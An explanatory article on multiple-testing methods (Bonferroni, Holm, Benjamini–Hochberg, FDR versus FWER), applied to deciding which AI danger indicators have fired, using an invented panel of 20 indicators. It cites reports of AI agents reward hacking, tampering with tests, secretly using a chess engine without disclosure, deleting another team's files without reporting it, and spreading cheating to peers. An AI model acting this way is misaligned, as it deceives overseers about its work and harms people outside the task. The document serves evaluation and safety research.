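# Deciding which AI danger indicators have fired: multiple testing and false discovery rate control under dependence

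## Many indicators, one panel: the problem and a running example

Multiple testing is the part of statistics that deals with many hypothesis tests at once. Each test carries a known risk of a false alarm, so in a large enough set, some tests will raise one by chance. Geneticists face this problem when they screen thousands of genes for a link to one disease. AI developers, outside evaluators and regulators face it when they monitor many danger indicators, which are measured signs that an AI system can do harm or tends to. Examples include how often a coding agent tampers with the tests that grade its work and how often a chatbot answers questions about making nerve agents. When several indicators look bad at once, somebody has to decide which have fired and which look bad only by chance.

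The geneticists' methods also apply here, but they make quite different assumptions about how the tests relate to one another. Those assumptions matter a lot for danger indicators because one model produces all the behaviour, often in response to the same prompts, and often a single other model grades it. The errors therefore tend to occur together, and nobody knows exactly how they are related.

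### Indicators in use

The AI security company Gray Swan keeps a public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, of how models behave on 17 safety benchmarks, and it contains many real indicators. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which is cheating to make a task look done. The indicator is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. As of early December 2026, it was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one bad run in which an agent assigned to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Readers of the tracker usually look at several numbers together. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has eight results, including 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users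 what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulating users), and GPT-6.2 Astra has sixteen.

A measured rate needs a threshold before it can fire as an indicator. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute compared safety frameworks as they stood in 2025 and found mostly qualitative thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI set numerical ones, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and to be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. Some thresholds serve as early warnings. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but did not reach the capability level itself.

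A model can land on the wrong side of a numerical threshold by chance. Suppose a developer checks the 1-in-20 rule with 100 restricted questions (a round number for illustration, not xAI's own). A model with a true answer rate of 4%, inside the limit, will answer 5 or more of them, and fail, about 37% of the time. A model with a true rate of 6% will answer 4 or fewer, and pass, about 28% of the time. Real counts can be even smaller. The US standards agency NIST looked for models that had solved tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, by finding the solution online. It identified three instances for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models, and the difference between three and one could easily be due to chance.

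Some public trackers collect incidents instead of rates. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 user reports, 45 of them about test tampering. Such collections help in choosing what to measure, but they can't be used for statistical tests as they stand because nobody knows how many runs had no incident.

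### An invented panel of 20

Comparing procedures takes one set of data to try them all on. The following set is invented; no laboratory ran these tests.

A developer watches a panel of 20 indicators and tests each one with 100 runs. Every run is either bad (the agent tampered, the chatbot answered) or not. An indicator's true rate is the share of runs that would be bad if the same tests continued forever. The developer tolerates a true rate of up to 1% on each indicator and treats 5% as dangerous, but can observe only the counts of bad runs. Those counts are 7, 6, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, a total of 47 bad runs in 2,000.

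Each indicator has its own null hypothesis, or null, which is the claim being tested. Here, the null is that the indicator's true rate is at most 1%. If we reject the null, we flag the indicator, meaning we say it has fired. A false alarm is a flag on an indicator whose null is true. A missed danger is an unflagged indicator whose true rate is above 1%.

The usual measure of evidence against a null is the p-value. (The e-value, a score that averages at most 1 when the null is true, is a newer alternative.) Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, defines a p-value $P$ as valid if, whenever the null is true,

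$$\Pr(P \le t) \le t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A p-value of 0.01 or less therefore occurs at most once in a hundred times when nothing is wrong. The p-value is not the probability that nothing is wrong, which also depends on how common dangerous indicators are.

For the panel the calculation is short. If the true rate is exactly 1% and the 100 runs are independent of one another, the number of bad runs follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value for $k$ bad runs is the chance of seeing $k$ or more:

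$$p(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.01^{\,j}\; 0.99^{\,100-j}.$$

The null also allows true rates below 1%, but a lower rate makes $k$ or more bad runs less likely. So 1% is the worst case, and a p-value that is valid there is valid for the whole null. It is easiest to compute these p-values by subtracting from 1. The chance of no bad runs is $0.99^{100} = 0.366$, which leaves 0.634 for one or more. The chance of exactly one is 0.370, which leaves 0.264 for two or more. The chance of exactly two is 0.185, which leaves 0.079 for three or more, and so on.

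| Bad runs in 100 | Indicators with this count | p-value: chance of this many or more at a true rate of 1% | Chance of this many or more at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.000071 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.00053 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0034 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.079 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.264 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.634 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last column gives the power of each possible cut-off. Power is the chance of flagging an indicator whose true rate is above the tolerated rate. It depends on how far above the true rate is, and the column assumes 5%, the rate the developer treats as dangerous. A developer who flags at 3 or more bad runs catches such an indicator 88% of the time. A developer who waits for 7 will hardly ever raise a false alarm but will miss such an indicator about three times out of four.

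Statistics cannot determine how to weigh these errors. Hemerik remarks that scientists often worry more about false positives, partly because a rejected null hypothesis leads to a publication and an unrejected one usually does not. In AI safety, false negatives may well matter more. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than doing an extra test.

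An indicator that did not fire has not necessarily passed. If the true rate is 2%, double what the developer tolerates, 100 runs will all be clean 13% of the time. A regulator who wants evidence of safety has to make danger the null hypothesis and test whether the data reject it.

The binomial formula also assumes that the runs for one indicator are independent, which real benchmarks may not fully meet. Faisal reports that Gray Swan's 25 scenarios share 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. If one variant is especially tempting, its five repeats may all show bad behavior together, and counting them as five separate pieces of evidence will make the p-value too small. For the invented panel, we assume that the runs for each indicator are independent.

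### Twenty tests at 0.10

The naive approach is to test every indicator at the same level, say 0.10, as if it were the only one. Eight of the 20 p-values fall below 0.10, so eight indicators fire.

To see what is wrong with this, suppose that all 20 nulls are true, that the results are independent, and that each test has a false alarm chance of exactly 0.10. With $m$ tests at level $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

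$$1-(1-\alpha)^m = 1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88.$$

For this panel the figure is slightly lower, 81% instead of 88%. Bad runs come in whole numbers, so a level of 0.10 means a cut-off of 3 bad runs, which a harmless indicator with a 1% rate of bad runs reaches with probability 0.079. A developer who tested every new model this way would raise a false alarm about most of the harmless models.

Eight flags still look like a lot. Twenty indicators, each with a true rate of exactly 1%, produce 1.6 false alarms per panel on average, and if they are independent, the chance of eight or more is below one in ten thousand. This suggests that at least some of the eight are real, but the inference depends heavily on independence.

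### Why indicators move together

At the opposite extreme, the 20 indicators are perfect copies of one another. The average number of false alarms is still 1.6, because averages add up regardless of dependence, but about 92% of panels have none and about 8% have twenty. The chance of at least one false alarm drops from 81% to 8%, while the chance of eight or more rises from almost nothing to 8%. Dependence can also raise the chance of at least one false alarm, to as much as 100%, if a false alarm on one indicator makes false alarms on others less likely. The false alarms are then spread more evenly across the panels.

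Real indicators lie somewhere between these extremes, most obviously because of general capability. A stronger model will tend to do better at biology, hacking and software engineering together. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers pick benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, to draw inferences about high-risk domains without testing each one exhaustively. A given model's true rates are fixed, so shared capability mainly affects which nulls are true together and does not by itself correlate the chance errors in the scores. Those errors do become correlated when the capability a model shows varies between test sessions, since a broken tool or a poor set-up lowers every score that depends on it. The distinction matters because the guarantees of most testing procedures, including all those in Hemerik's text that control a false alarm rate, take the true rates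 as fixed and cover only chance errors.

The wording of a shared prompt can have a large effect on a model's behavior. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess as a test of its ability. The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang added a short definition of "your own ability", the model used the engine in none of 5 runs. Any indicators that shared the original prompt would also have shared its ambiguity.

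A shared prompt does not always move indicators the same way, though. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three versions of the instructions. The strictest warning against cheating cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. The cheating that remained also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. On a panel with one indicator for each kind of cheating, a change of prompt could therefore lower one indicator and raise the other. That would be a problem for procedures that need positive dependence, which roughly means that when one indicator is high, the others tend to be high too.

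Indicators can also be dependent because they share a grader. Petri is an open-source testing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic explains that an auditor model converses with the model under test, and a judge model scores each transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy. The same judge scores every dimension from the same transcripts, so a judge that is too severe will inflate many indicators at once. The dimensions may also share scenarios with other people's tests, since *Inspect Petri*, a version Meridian Labs made with the UK AI Security Institute, comes with over 170 ready-made scenarios.

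That would be a small worry if graders were reliable, but the evidence on this is mixed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used hidden tests, a model judge and a detector of edits to the test files to measure cheating on programming problems, and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable, and plants cheats in the tasks so that software can detect them automatically. Planting cheats removes the need for a shared judge, but indicators can still share prompts, and a panel that listed all three *EvilGenie* measures would count the same runs three times.

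Agents can also influence each other directly. In experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, let agents see a record of their teammates' work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If the agents in a test can read one another's work, a single early cheat may raise several indicators, and it will also make the runs within each indicator dependent.

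A developer cannot simply measure how the indicators depend on each other and correct for it. Twenty indicators form 190 pairs, and even knowing all 190 correlations exactly would not determine how often eight indicators are wrong at the same time. Procedures that work under arbitrary dependence are therefore appealing, because they assume nothing about the joint behaviour of the results.

### One verdict on the panel, or twenty

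One such procedure is very simple, because it answers an easier question. The global null is the claim that every null on the panel is true: all 20 indicators are at or below 1%, and nothing is wrong. Bonferroni's global test rejects this claim at level $\alpha$ if the smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $\alpha/m$. The proof, as Hemerik gives it, takes one line. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so under the global null

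$$\Pr\!\left(\min_i P_i \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\right) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Pr\!\left(P_i \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\right) \;\le\; m\cdot\frac{\alpha}{m} \;=\; \alpha.$$

This holds however the p-values depend on one another. In the invented panel, the smallest p-value is 0.000071, and 20 × 0.000071 = 0.0014. The developer can therefore reject the global null at 0.10, or even at 0.01, without accounting for shared judges or shared prompts.

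The developer has learned that at least one of the 20 true rates exceeds 1%. The obvious candidate is the indicator with 7 bad runs. This particular test does justify that conclusion, but only with a further argument, since the proof above covers only the case in which all 20 nulls are true. The other seven flags remain unresolved.

With other global tests there may be no suspect at all. Imagine that every indicator had come back with exactly 2 bad runs. No single p-value would be below 0.264, and nobody would flag anything. Yet the total would be 40 bad runs in 2,000, where a true rate of 1% leads one to expect 20, and if all the runs are independent the chance of 40 or more is below one in ten thousand. A test on the pooled count would reject the global null emphatically and point nowhere. (It would also need that independence. Hemerik gives a similar warning about Fisher's method, another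 way of pooling evidence, which often rejects too readily when p-values depend on each other positively.)

A more practical objection is that, for current AI systems, the global null is often not a serious possibility. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. If a developer already expects some indicator to exceed 1%, rejecting "nothing is wrong" adds very little. The developer needs to know which indicators exceed it, because the right response depends on the indicator. A high rate of test tampering is a reason to distrust the model's other scores and to look at how training rewarded the tampering. If the safeguards on chemical weapons fail, the developer has a reason to hold back the release. To choose between these responses, the developer needs a separate decision on each of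 the 20 indicators and some limit on the errors across all 20 decisions.

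## Limiting any false alarm, or limiting the share of false alarms

To limit errors across all 20 decisions, the developer can either cap the chance of raising any false alarm or accept some false alarms as long as they make up a small share of the flags.

### Error rates for a whole panel

Whatever procedure the developer uses, each indicator ends up in one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
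|---|---|---|---|
| Null true (rate at most 1%) | $V$ (false alarms) | $U$ | $m_0$ |
| Null false (rate above 1%) | $S$ | $T$ (missed dangers) | $m-m_0$ |
| Total | $R$ | $m-R$ | $m$ |

The developer sees only $m$ and $R$. Everything else depends on which nulls are true, which nobody knows. The share of true nulls is $\pi_0 = m_0/m$.

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false alarm anywhere on the panel. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of flags that are false in one run of the panel, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that share:

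$$\text{FWER} = \Pr(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDP} = \frac{V}{\max(R,1)}, \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}(\text{FDP}).$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the FDP 0 when nothing fires. The expected value is an average over repetitions of the whole panel, with the same true rates and fresh runs each time. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed controlling the FDR. They took the name from Soric, who in 1989 had called a rejected null a "statistical discovery".

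The FWER and the FDR can differ widely. Suppose ten indicators track dangers so large that they always fire, and an eleventh, which tracks no real danger, fires half the time. The FWER is 50%. The FDP is 1/11 in half of the runs and 0 in the others, so the FDR is about 4.5%.

The FDR can never be the larger of the two. If there is no false alarm, the FDP is 0. If there is at least one, the FDP is at most 1, because false alarms cannot outnumber flags. So in every run

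$$\text{FDP} \le \mathbf{1}\{V \ge 1\},$$

where the right-hand side is 1 if there is a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Taking expected values on both sides gives FDR ≤ FWER. When the global null is true, every flag is false, so the FDP is exactly 1 whenever anything fires. The two sides are then equal in every run, and the FDR equals the FWER.

It follows that any procedure that keeps the FWER at or below 0.10 also keeps the FDR at or below 0.10. A procedure that limits the FDR is guaranteed to limit the FWER only when every null is true, which statisticians call weak control. Strong control means that the limit on the FWER holds whichever nulls are true. From here on, "controlling the FWER" means strong control.

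### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni procedure flags every indicator whose p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. Its proof is almost the proof of Bonferroni's global test, except that the sum runs only over the true nulls, since a false alarm can come from nowhere else:

$$\text{FWER} = \Pr\!\left(P_i \le \tfrac{\alpha}{m} \text{ for some true null } i\right) \le \sum_{\text{true nulls}} \Pr\!\left(P_i \le \tfrac{\alpha}{m}\right) \le m_0\cdot\frac{\alpha}{m} = \pi_0\,\alpha \le \alpha.$$

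This argument, which the global test lacked, justifies flagging individual indicators. Like that test, it holds under arbitrary dependence among the p-values, because the sum is always an upper limit.

On the panel at α = 0.10, the p-value threshold is 0.10/20 = 0.005. The indicators with 7, 6 and 5 bad runs fire, and the one with 5 has a p-value of 0.0034. The three indicators with 4 bad runs each have a p-value of 0.018 and do not fire.

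The bound in the proof is $\pi_0\alpha$, so if half of the nulls are false, Bonferroni holds the FWER to 0.05 when the developer asked only for 0.10. Holm's procedure recovers some of this slack. In Hemerik's description it works in rounds:

1. Compare all $m$ p-values with $\alpha/m$ and flag those at or below it.
2. If $r$ indicators have fired so far, compare the remaining p-values with the higher bar $\alpha/(m-r)$.
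3. Repeat until a round adds no flags.

Raising the bar still keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below $\alpha$, however the p-values depend on one another. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every true null has a p-value above $\alpha/m_0$, by the same sum as before, now with $m_0$ terms of $\alpha/m_0$ each. In that case, Holm never flags a true null. Until it flags one, all $m_0$ true nulls remain unflagged, so the bar is at most $\alpha/m_0$ and all their p-values are above it.

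On the panel, Holm's first round flags the same three indicators as Bonferroni. The second round compares the other 17 with 0.10/17 = 0.0059, finds none below it, and stops. Holm always flags at least what Bonferroni flags, but here it flags nothing more. An indicator with 4 bad runs would fire only after 15 others had, when the threshold reaches 0.10/5 = 0.02. Statisticians have conjectured that no method can uniformly improve on Holm without further assumptions, though according to Hemerik there is no proof.

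This protection reduces the test's power. An indicator with a true rate of 5% has an 88% chance of being caught with the naive cut-off of 3 bad runs, but a 56% chance with Bonferroni's cut-off of 5.

Little of the loss comes from having to allow for every possible dependence. Bonferroni adds up probabilities as if no two false alarms ever happened together, and *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) notes that rare independent events hardly ever do. If the developer knew that the 20 results were independent, the bar could rise only from 0.005 to $1-0.9^{1/20}$ = 0.00525, which would not add any flags. Only strong positive dependence would allow a much higher bar, up to 0.10 if the 20 results were perfect copies.

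### What an FDR of 0.10 does not promise

The FDR is an average over repeated panels, but the developer has only one panel. Suppose that five indicators are dangerous and always fire, while the other 15 are harmless but share a judge model that is occasionally far too severe. In 2 panels out of 15, all the harmless indicators fire, and in the rest none does. When they all fire, 15 of the 20 flags are false, so the FDP is 75%. In the other panels it is 0%. The FDR is therefore 2/15 × 0.75 = 0.10, exactly on target, although every panel has an FDP of either 0% or 75%.

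The FWER is also a long-run rate. Hemerik notes that if all nulls are true and an indicator fires, a false alarm is certain, whatever the nominal level. But a procedure that holds the FWER to 0.10 would still have to limit panels like the bad ones above to at most one in ten.

Reading only part of the list causes a different problem. The standard way to control the FDR, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ indicators with the smallest p-values. Suppose a panel of 20 has 18 coding indicators that are certain to fire and two harmless weapons indicators, whose p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold for a weapons indicator is then about 0.095, and at least one of the two fires in 18% of panels. Over the whole list the FDR is only 1%, because any false flags are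 outnumbered by 18 true ones. For a biosecurity team that reads only the weapons flags, the FDR is 18%, because every weapons flag is false.

An FWER guarantee carries over to any part of the list, because a list without false alarms has none in any of its parts. For the FDR, Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026) show in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* that choosing a set freely after seeing the data requires simultaneous control, which limits the expected value of the highest FDP among all the sets one may choose. Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg generally does not provide this limit.

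The weapons example also contains a third difficulty, which Finner and Roters raised in 2001. Indicators that are certain to fire lower the standard for all the others. In the invented panel of 20, the two indicators with 3 bad runs rank seventh and eighth. The Benjamini–Hochberg bar there is at most 8 × 0.10/20 = 0.04, well below their p-value of 0.079, so neither fires. If the developer adds 40 indicators that every current model fails, the two rank 47th and 48th of 60, the bar rises to 48 × 0.10/60 = 0.08, and both fire. The developer then flags the same eight original indicators as under the naive approach, though nothing about those indicators has changed. The FDR is still under control because the 40 true flags lower the share of false ones.

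| Procedure at α = 0.10 | Bar for the indicators with 3 bad runs (p = 0.079), original panel | Same bar after adding 40 certain flags | Original indicators flagged after adding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.005 | 0.0017 | 2 |
| Holm | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.04 | 0.08 | 8 |

Bonferroni becomes stricter because it now divides the significance level by 60, and it no longer flags the indicator with 5 bad runs. Holm flags the 40 added indicators in its first round, stops counting them, and ends up flagging the same three original indicators as before. A team can pad the list this way by accident if it splits one well-known bad habit into a dozen near-identical indicators.

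In *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, Frane (2020) cites Finner and Roters among the reasons why FDR control is no general substitute for FWER control. That seems right, but the argument is as much about which indicators are on the panel as about the error rate. The problem is much smaller on a panel with no indicators that are bound to fire.

### The expected number of false flags, and the chance of a bad list

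Another useful error rate is the expected number of false flags, $\mathbb{E}(V)$, or the per-family error rate. It counts two false flags as twice as bad as one, while the FWER counts them the same. *Why are two mistakes not worse than one?* (2016) proposes it for clinical studies for roughly this reason. *Multiple hypotheses testing and expected number of type I errors* (Finner and Roters, 2002) uses it to study how FWER and FDR procedures behave when every null is true.

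Controlling the expected number of false flags is stricter than controlling the FWER at the same numerical level, and Bonferroni does both. The advantage of this rate is that the developer can treat it as a budget and set it above the usual 0.10. Flagging each of $m$ indicators when its p-value is at most $b/m$ gives at most $b$ false flags on average, under arbitrary dependence. With a budget of one false flag per panel of 20, the threshold is 0.05 and six indicators fire. Because bad runs come in whole numbers, each indicator's chance of a false flag is at most about 0.018, not 0.05, so the expected number of false flags across the panel is at most 0.37.

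Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, use the same arithmetic to judge a list after the fact. In a cancer drug study of 10 patient characteristics, the third smallest p-value was 0.091. They multiply it by 10 to get 0.91 expected false positives among the top three, and estimate that about two of the three are real. On the panel, eight indicators had 3 or more bad runs, and subtracting the 1.6 expected false alarms leaves about six real dangers. This estimate is rough, and it can be far off in any one panel when indicators move together.

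The other rate is the probability that the FDP exceeds a set share $\gamma$, known as false discovery exceedance. It addresses the severe judge above, since a developer could demand at most a 10% chance that more than a fifth of the flags are false. It helps little with small panels. With $\gamma$ = 0.10 and fewer than ten flags, a single false flag exceeds the permitted share, so the requirement is as strict as controlling the FWER. Hemerik tried one such method on 31 predictors of house prices, where Bonferroni and Holm had each flagged 10. The method also flagged 10 with $\gamma$ = 0.10, and it flagged 12 with $\gamma$ = 0.20.

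### Matching the rate to the decision

The FWER suits a panel on which any single flag halts a deployment, because one false positive is enough to cause the full harm, however many other flags are correct. Frane gives the medical counterpart. If success on any one of five outcomes can win approval for a drug, then testing each at 0.05 approves a useless drug about 23% of the time.

But if halting is the only consequence of a flag, a halt is unwarranted only when nothing is wrong with the model. In that case the FDR and the FWER are equal, so an FDR procedure at 0.10 would limit unwarranted halts just as well. Controlling the FWER is more useful when each flag also has consequences of its own. For example, a false flag on nerve agents may oblige the developer to rebuild a safeguard before resuming, or to notify a regulator, and that work is unnecessary even if a flag on test tampering is correct.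 Most halts probably involve such consequences, because somebody has to say what must change before the model can ship.

Controlling the FDR makes sense when the flagged indicators are leads to investigate. If investigators will read transcripts for every flagged indicator, one false lead in ten wastes only about a tenth of their time. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* gives a similar example from brain imaging, where about sixteen thousand tests are run on one data set and marking one or two extra spots as active would do little harm. The FDR is also an average over repetitions, so it suits a team that tests a new panel every few weeks better than it suits a single decision about a single model.

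Bad experiences can change which error rate researchers choose to limit. Pawitan and Sjölander recount that geneticists spent roughly two decades chasing candidate genes, few of which held up in later studies. Having wasted so much work on false leads, researchers settled on a Bonferroni threshold of $5\times10^{-8}$ when scans of millions of variants became possible, although it surely misses real effects.

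Flagged indicators also tend to look worse than they are. For example, if an indicator fires at 5 or more bad runs in 100 and its true rate is 3%, it can fire only when the test overestimates that rate as 5% or more. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) warns that effects selected as discoveries tend to be overestimates, and recommends confirming their size in new data.

### What counts as one family

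All of these procedures depend on which tests the developer judges together as a family. Suppose the developer releases a new version every month and tests each on the same 20 indicators. If each release is its own family, Bonferroni's cut-off is 5 bad runs. If the whole year is one family, $m$ is 240, the p-value threshold drops to 0.0004, and the cut-off rises to 7. The chance of catching an indicator with a true rate of 5% then falls from 56% to 23%. But if every indicator has a true rate of exactly 1% and the results are independent, a developer who treats each release separately will raise at least one false alarm in more than half of all years.

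Pawitan and Sjölander give an awkward example. The lowest p-value in their cancer study was 0.007, for a measure of how well patients function. Multiplied by 10, it becomes 0.07, which is not significant at 0.05. But if a second research group asks for only that variable, it has a single test and a significant result from the same data. A biosecurity team that receives only one indicator from the panel, with 4 bad runs and a p-value of 0.018, is in the same position.

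*When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that resolves many such cases. Under this rule, you adjust if and only if you give some results more emphasis because their p-values are small, and the family is the set from which you picked them. A developer who publishes all 20 rates side by side and draws no conclusion from any of them does not need to adjust. If the developer delays a release because one p-value was small, the family is all 20. If a regulator looks over the panels of twelve developers and investigates the worst figure, the family is all 240. By this rule, the biosecurity team should ask why it received that indicator. If a colleague sent the indicator because it looked bad, the family is the whole panel.

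For most developers, this makes one release the natural family, since they make decisions release by release. A year makes sense for a regulator who reviews a company annually and acts on the worst thing that happened. Frane describes the choice as somewhat subjective but not completely arbitrary, much like the choice of a sample size, which seems fair.

Hoffmann and colleagues say that the rule doesn't help when researchers hope to confirm the null, as companies typically do when they compare the safety of a new treatment with that of an old one. A developer who wants to ship a model is in the same position and benefits from a large family of tests. Adding 40 indicators on which no model ever misbehaves reduces the number of flags from three to two under both Bonferroni and Holm. Somebody other than the developer should therefore fix the list of indicators before the runs begin, or at least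 hold a dated copy of it. US drug guidance quoted by Pawitan and Sjölander already takes a similar approach, requiring the analysis plan to set out any adjustment or explain why none is necessary.

### The case against any adjustment

Some scientists reject any adjustment for multiple comparisons. The best-known statement of this view is *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, by the epidemiologist Rothman (1990). He argues that adjustment assumes a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the first explanation for any observation, and that this contradicts empirical research's premise that nature follows regular laws. Adjustment also makes researchers miss real associations. In Pawitan and Sjölander's summary, Rothman wants scientists to pursue every unusual finding and accept that some will mislead them.

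Much of this fits danger indicators fairly well, since for current models the global null (that every null hypothesis is true) is hardly credible, and missed dangers can be worse than false alarms. But the need to adjust does not depend on the global null. *Review of: "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"* (Goeman, 2022) gives the example of 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level. The chance of at least one false positive is 64% if all 20 nulls are true, and still 60% if two of them are false. Textbooks use the global null because it is usually the worst case, and strong control limits the chance of a false positive whichever nulls are true.

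Rubin, whose earlier paper Goeman was reviewing, has since restated the objection more carefully. In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin (2026) points out that there is only one opportunity to wrongly reject any one null, and that the chance of doing so remains α however many other tests one runs. On this view, the FWER concerns a claim about the whole set of nulls and supports no conclusion about a particular one.

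The first half of this is true, since watching 19 other indicators does not raise an indicator's own false alarm chance. The second half conflicts with the Bonferroni proof above, which gives a 90% chance that every flag on the panel is correct. A developer also acts on whichever indicators fire, not on one chosen in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a drug company that tests three doses, finds an effect only for the third, and markets that one, claiming to have tested three separate hypotheses. Under Rubin's rule, the company need not adjust for multiple testing. Goeman adds that the rule lets a researcher claim that two particular colours of jelly bean cause acne but forbids the weaker claim that at least one colour does.

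Rothman's other complaint is that adjustment shields findings from scrutiny by labelling them as chance, and it has more force in practice. Frane replies that this describes a misuse, since a result that misses the threshold has not been shown to be chance. Frane is right, but organisations do misuse results in this way, and a release team under time pressure may well treat an indicator that did not fire as fine. The developer can avoid this mistake with the three indicators that had 4 bad runs by giving each one another 500 runs, even if it does not halt the release over them. That would settle most of the doubt, because a true rate of 1% produces about 5 bad runs in 500 and a true rate of 5% produces about 25.

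## The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and the positive dependence it needs

Bonferroni and Holm both flag only three indicators and leave out the three with 4 bad runs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR instead of the FWER, and at the same α of 0.10 it flags those three as well. BH doesn't require an estimate of how the indicators depend on one another, but it is guaranteed to control the FDR only under some kinds of dependence.

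### The rule on the panel

In symbols, with $p_{(k)}$ as the $k$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values, the BH rule is to find

$$k^* = \max\left\{k : p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\alpha}{m}\right\}$$

and flag the indicators with the $k^*$ smallest p-values. If no $k$ qualifies, flag nothing. Each rank thus has its own line, and with α = 0.10 and 20 indicators the lines rise in steps of 0.005.

| Rank $k$ | Bad runs | p-value | Line $k\alpha/m$ | On or below the line? |
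|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.000071 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | 0.00053 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0034 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.030 | yes |
| 7 | 3 | 0.079 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 3 | 0.079 | 0.040 | no |
| 9–11 | 2 | 0.264 | 0.045–0.055 | no |
| 12–16 | 1 | 0.634 | 0.060–0.080 | no |
| 17–20 | 0 | 1 | 0.085–0.100 | no |

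The largest qualifying rank is 6, so six indicators fire.

A developer who runs $m$ tests and flags every p-value at or below a threshold $t$ will raise at most $mt$ false alarms on average. Dividing $mt$ by the number of flags gives a cautious estimate of the share that are false. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) shows that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags as many hypotheses as possible while keeping this estimate at or below α. On the panel, a threshold of 0.018 gives at most 0.37 expected false alarms among six flags, or 6%. Raising the threshold to 0.079 would add two flags but raise the estimate to 1.6 false alarms among eight, or 20%.

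BH is a step-up procedure. It starts at the largest p-value and moves down the list until it meets one on or below its line. That indicator fires, and so does every indicator ranked before it, even one whose p-value is above its own line. At α = 0.07, for example, the lines for ranks 4, 5 and 6 are 0.014, 0.0175 and 0.021. The first two of the tied p-values of 0.018 are above their lines, but the third is below, so all three indicators fire. In an exercise in Hemerik, even the smallest p-value is above its line. The five p-values are 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720, and α is 0.05. The first two are above their lines of 0.01 and 0.02, but the third is exactly on its line of 0.03, so BH flags all three. Holm flags none. BH's result is reasonable if the goal is to limit the share of false flags, because five true nulls would produce on average only 0.15 p-values of 0.03 or less, and here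 there are three.

An indicator's cut-off therefore depends on the rest of the panel. An indicator with 5 or more bad runs always fires. One with 4 fires only if at least four indicators have 4 or more, and one with 3 fires only if at least sixteen have 3 or more.

### The heart attack trial

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. They applied it to the 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events after treatment began. The table shows each p-value next to its BH threshold at α = 0.05.

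| Rank | p-value | BH line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 |
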